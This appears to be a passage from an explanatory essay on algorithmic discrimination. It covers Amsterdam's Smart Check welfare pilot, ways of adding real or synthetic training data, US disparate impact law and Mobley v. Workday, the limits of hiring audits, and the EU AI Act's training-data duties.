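Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted another 12 months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a heavily biased algorithm. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

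The city's register entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes its expected advantages. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and selected applications better than staff did. The pilot contradicted the claim about selection and cast doubt on the claim about equal treatment. The entry also stresses that the model only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, another carried out the investigation and a third made the final decision. These checks could prevent a wrongful rejection, but applicants could still go through the stress of a wrongful investigation.

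European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organisation knows of. It let outsiders examine results that most governments keep secret, but the journalists had to trust the totals they received. City staff also couldn't reproduce their original split between training and test cases. Their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding error, although the overall findings were the same. The audit is good evidence that the pilot went badly, but it is too limited to establish why.

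### When does more data help?

Training Smart Check on another 3,400 past investigations would probably not have fixed it, because the same caseworkers would have chosen whom to investigate and applied the same vague label.

A random sample of applicants would have been more useful. If 7% of applicants are worth investigating, 1,000 random checks would find about 70 of them and show the true rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. That is enough to set a sensible threshold, but a group that makes up a fifth of applicants would supply only about 14 of the 70 cases, too few to train a reliable model for it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter from the city to its council, describes a similar plan to add random checks to those that staff start because of a warning sign, then compare the results to see whether bias plays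 a role. However, random checks put more innocent people under investigation.

#### Merging data from several sources

Hospitals often enlarge a small dataset by adding records from other hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using US intensive-care records and models that predict which patients will die. They found that adding another hospital's data can reduce overall accuracy and worsen results for the subgroup the model already serves worst.

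Suppose a hospital has records of only 100 patients from group B, of whom 10 died, and the true death rate is 10%. With so few patients, an estimate of the rate is typically off by about 3 percentage points. A second hospital offers 900 more records from group B, but it admits only the sickest patients, and 25% of them died. Combining the records gives a rate of 23.5%, which replaces a chance error of about 3 points with a systematic error of 13.5. If the death rate at the second hospital were 11%, the combined rate would be 10.9%, with a chance error of about 1 point, and the extra data would improve the estimate.

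Shen and colleagues express this as a distance between the training data and the patients the model will be used on. For a common family of distance measures,

distance of the combined data ≤ (share from source 1 × distance of source 1) + (share from source 2 × distance of source 2).

If a hospital has 1,000 records at a distance of 0.1 and adds 9,000 at a distance of 0.5, the distance of the combined data could rise to as much as 0.46. The larger sample may still be worth using, because adding data also reduces chance errors. The researchers suggest estimating each source's distance from a small sample and adding the closest sources first. Training and testing a model on every combination would take too much work, because 11 other hospitals can be combined in 2,047 ways.

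A team that adds data to help one group should therefore test the result on that group at its own hospital.

#### Synthetic cases

If no more real records are available, a team can generate synthetic ones with a model trained on real ones. For example, *MedEqualizer* (2025) describes a system that looks for combinations of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 patients and generates more records for them. One of its generators learns from all the patients, then produces records for a chosen group. This gives the generator more data to learn from, but the records it produces for a small group may show patterns that belong to other groups. Training a generator on the small group alone would leave it with fewer than 150 examples.

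Synthetic cases have worked well in some medical imaging experiments. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), researchers added 40,000 synthetic images, balanced across groups, to real ones. They measured performance by a correlation between predictions and true diagnoses, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Average | Worst subgroup |
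|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| All real images and 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Discarding real images to balance the data helped the worst subgroup slightly but lowered the average, while adding synthetic images improved both. A score of 0.33 is still poor, however. When the researchers had only 500 real images, adding the same 40,000 synthetic ones made the results worse, because the differences between synthetic and real images overwhelmed the few real examples. The method therefore worked best when there was already plenty of real data.

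Another approach is to train a network on synthetic images first and then on real ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), this improved chest X-ray models for all eight groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity in one collection. In another, it improved them for every group except Asian women, for whom there was no significant difference. Gaps in missed diagnoses also narrowed, and the benefit did not come at another group's expense.

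*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that generating cases until every group is the same size is not necessarily the best way to reduce a disparity, especially if the team also wants to keep the model accurate. Synthetic cases also inherit any faults in the labels. If Amsterdam had generated 10,000 artificial investigations, they would have contained the same judgements as the 3,400 real ones.

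### Should the system exist at all?

Some of Smart Check's critics would have objected even if the pilot had gone well. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

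Better data cannot answer this objection. More accurate labels might make the model better at selecting people for investigation, but the critics dispute whether it should select them. Amnesty International (2023) goes further and says experience shows that it is virtually impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.

The main reply is that caseworkers discriminate too. After the pilot, Amsterdam returned to a process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, when nobody had tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city told the council that it could not prevent bias entirely because everyone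 has it. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always called the old process discriminatory.

The reply is a good argument against comparing an algorithm with a perfect process that doesn't exist. It would have been a stronger argument for Smart Check if the model had outperformed the caseworkers in the pilot, but it did not. The city also had other choices, such as investigating fewer people or choosing whom to investigate at random.

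Random selection would give every applicant the same chance of being investigated, without any training data. But it would also wrongly investigate more people, possibly almost twice as many. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, so they wrongly investigated at least 3.5% of all applicants. If the city investigated a random 7%, and 7% of applicants had errors worth finding, it would wrongly investigate about 6.5%.

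People who depend on benefits may weigh these trade-offs differently from everyone else. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients would trust it even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In Britain, many participants preferred a human even if the AI was just as fast and accurate, and the option to appeal to a human made little difference.

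## Does the law require the source to be identified?

In the United States, someone who sues over losing a job because of faulty software generally doesn't have to prove whether the data or the model was at fault. She has to identify the practice that harmed her group, and that can be the use of the software as a whole. The source of the fault matters more once the employer tries to justify the software.

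### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It allows claims for disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and for disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral, whatever the employer intended.

In a disparate treatment case, the claimant must show that a protected attribute was a motivating factor in the decision, even if there were other factors. The claim is easy to win if an employer programmed its software to reject women, but much harder if the software learned to do so from old records, because an employer can know that a practice hurts a group without intending it.

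A disparate impact case has up to three steps, set out in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law. The claimant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can still win by pointing to a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

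Title VII also rules out some ways of correcting a biased algorithm. An employer may not adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race or sex, so it can't equalise false positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. The ban doesn't mention training data, so it's arguable whether an employer may reweight past cases by race.

### What counts as the practice?

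A claimant must show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparity. But if she can show that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

Suppose an employer puts applicants through three stages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
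| Pass the résumé model | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Of these, pass a written test | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Of these, get the job after an interview | 150 (50%) | 90 (50%) |

The elements are easy to separate here. The claimant can challenge the résumé model, and the employer doesn't have to justify the test, because the test doesn't cause the disparity. If the employer instead feeds the résumés and test answers into one model that gives each applicant a single score, nobody passes or fails the test separately, so there are no pass rates to compare. An expert could retrain the model without the test answers, but the result might depend on which other variables remained.

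Data and design can be just as hard to separate. In the earlier bank example, 5 points of the gap disappeared only when both the data and the model changed. If a hiring model behaved like this and the claimant had to prove each cause's share, she would have no good way to divide those 5 points. The exception could spare her from having to do so. She may not need it, since applicants don't go through the training data and the model's design as separate stages. Each applicant gets one score, and the employer's practice is to use that score.

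The source becomes more important at the second step. Suppose the employer trained the model on managers' ratings and defends it as a good predictor of performance. If the managers underrated women, the claimant can reply that the ratings are a faulty label, so predicting them accurately doesn't show that the model is necessary. At the third step, she could propose a model trained on a better label. A retraining experiment can show that this alternative narrows the gap, even if nobody can fully explain why.

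Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that 1.5 million claimants could not sue together over a policy of leaving decisions to individual managers, because the policy was not a sufficiently uniform practice. An algorithm, by contrast, is a single process, and an expert can run it again with different inputs. Kim and Eisler add that a model's opacity hurts the defendant more than the claimant, because a company that can't explain its model will struggle to prove that it needs the model.

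They suggest that a claimant could propose removing a variable correlated with race, retraining on more representative data or using a simpler model. Any of these can fail or make things worse, as the kidney equations and the merged hospital records showed. But a court can have each one tested on the same applicants. Equally accurate models often treat groups differently, so one of these changes may well work.

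Kim and Eisler admit that no wave of successful lawsuits has followed, and mainly blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. The proposed remedies are to let testers submit invented applications, make companies report outcomes by group and give regulators access to aggregate results. These would help a great deal with the first step but less with the second, because no one can tell from outcome figures whether the label was any good.

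### Should code, data and design have different rules?

Edwin Eboigbe wants courts to distinguish between sources. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), the proposal matches three causes to three legal theories:

- A discriminatory rule that somebody wrote into the code belongs under disparate treatment.
- A pattern that the system absorbed from skewed data belongs under disparate impact.
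- A design choice that nobody tested for discrimination, such as which variables to use or what to predict, belongs under a duty to investigate, which the law has barely developed.

In some cases, the source of discrimination is easy to identify. The EEOC accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of using software that automatically rejected applicants because of their age, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. If the accusation was right, the discrimination came from a rule in the code.

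The hospital algorithm that predicted cost is harder to classify as a case of biased design or biased data. Predicting cost was a design choice, but it harmed Black patients only because the data recorded lower spending on them at the same level of illness. ZIP codes raise the same problem. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* classifies a lender's decision to give weight to ZIP codes as biased design. Yet ZIP codes correlate with race only because of segregated housing, which is a pattern in the data.

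An algorithm's design can also be challenged as intentional discrimination. In *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a case about housing advertisements, the government alleged that Meta had intentionally discriminated through its design and use of algorithms, according to *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article. The article lists several conceivable remedies, including abandoning the algorithms and removing race from the data. The case settled in 2022, so we don't know which theory would have won.

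Eboigbe is right that the categories matter to a defendant. A vendor might say that nobody wrote a discriminatory rule and that the model only learned from customers' records. That is a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but in a disparate impact case it comes close to admitting that the software caused the disparity. The categories are useful for examining conduct, by asking whether anybody wrote the rule, checked the data or tested the design, but they work badly if a claimant has to choose one cause before she can sue, because the rule, the data and the design may all have contributed.

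American regulators have not usually required that choice. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other agencies, listed data, opacity, and design and use as different sources of discrimination, but said that existing law applied to automated systems generally. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to Eboigbe's third category. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes the Act's duty of reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company can breach that duty whether the risk came from its data or its design.

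### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate impact claims go ahead. Workday had argued that it was only a software vendor, but she held that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had given no facts to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

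Mobley had to plausibly allege a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between the two. He identified the practice as the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. He alleged that the tools relied on biased training data and on personality tests that disadvantage people with mental health conditions. Workday objected that its tools differed from one employer to another. Judge Lin answered that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component, and did not require him to say how much of the harm came from the data and how much from the tests.

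For causation, the judge relied on the number and timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in the data, and published research. She also mentioned Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. This is enough to start a case but not to win one. If the software let through 10% of similar applicants, the chance of 100 independent rejections in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. If it let through 2%, the chance would be 13%. The 100 decisions are also not really independent, because related software made them. To prove a disparity, Mobley needs to know what happened to other applicants.

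In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the court accepted that the complaint plausibly described a uniform policy applied to all applicants. The claimants in *Dukes* lacked such a common practice.

The claimants have had less success getting evidence. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. The judge found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). A company may therefore know much more about its model's disparities than the people suing it can find out, which supports Kim and Eisler's diagnosis.

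On June 22, Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with one woman's claim that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. She threw out another claimant's race claim and the theory that Workday was liable for using the tools on its own applicants, because the court had not given permission to add them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers control their own hiring.

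The age claim faces a separate risk. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported in March 2026. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that both sides were still gathering evidence in July.

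### Federal policy since April 2025

The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* also reports that EEOC guidance on assessing the impact of hiring algorithms was deleted.

Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* points out that the order doesn't stop private lawsuits such as Mobley's. States can also enforce their own laws. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and issued an opinion on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler read it as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims, but add that a later administration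 can reverse the opinion. For now, private claimants must do much of the work of finding a disparity, although they have the least access to the data.

### What hiring audits miss

An audit could supply some of the missing evidence. Many audits start with the four-fifths rule, an EEOC guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026) warn in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that the rule flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 60%, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 65% of the time. If it selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but the tool passes because the ratio is 84%.

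Better statistics fix that problem, but Raghavan and Kim say that all tests of this kind compare only how often each group succeeds. A tool that picks the best applicants from one group and random applicants from another could pass them all.

Averages can hide a disparity too. Suppose one vendor's tool screens for two kinds of job, with 1,000 applicants from each group for each.

| Selected | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
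|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 67% |
| Finance jobs | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 60% |
| Both together | 900 (45%) | 900 (45%) | 100% |

The combined figures look perfect, although the tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs. A 2026 Stanford study found roughly this pattern in 4 million real applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool failed the rule for their group. If the tool had advanced them at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward. Many positions had few applicants, so some failures will be due to chance, and the 26% can't be read as the share of Black applicants who suffered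 discrimination.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case. The city sets no pass mark. Auditors may also combine several employers' data in some circumstances, which can produce the problem shown in the table.

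If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 applicants in each group do, the ratio of the two shares is 100%. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 16 from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio that matters is between the interview rates, and it is 25%. The audit also doesn't have to establish why a gap exists, so an employer that finds one won't know whether to change the label, the variables or the threshold.

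### Europe's duties for training data

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets rules that apply before anyone has proved harm. Under Article 10, as adopted in 2024, the data behind a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Applied properly, that last duty would have required developers to consider whether cost is a good measure of medical need.

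To look for disparities, a developer has to know who belongs to which group, but European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10 therefore permits developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other organisations, and delete it after correcting the bias.

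These duties don't require anyone to determine how much each source contributed to a disparity. Good data are not enough to prevent one, but other articles address some of the remaining causes through duties on risk management, accuracy and feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

None of this applies yet to most of the systems in question. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

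Some critics want to leave the problem to the courts. *The Litigation Solution* argues that rules like the EU's wrongly assume that developers can define bias objectively and remove it in advance without giving up accuracy, privacy or innovation. The conflicts between measures of fairness support the claim that developers can't define bias objectively. But lawsuits are slow, and they depend on evidence that companies can withhold. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminated, and the claimants could not see the company's own tests.
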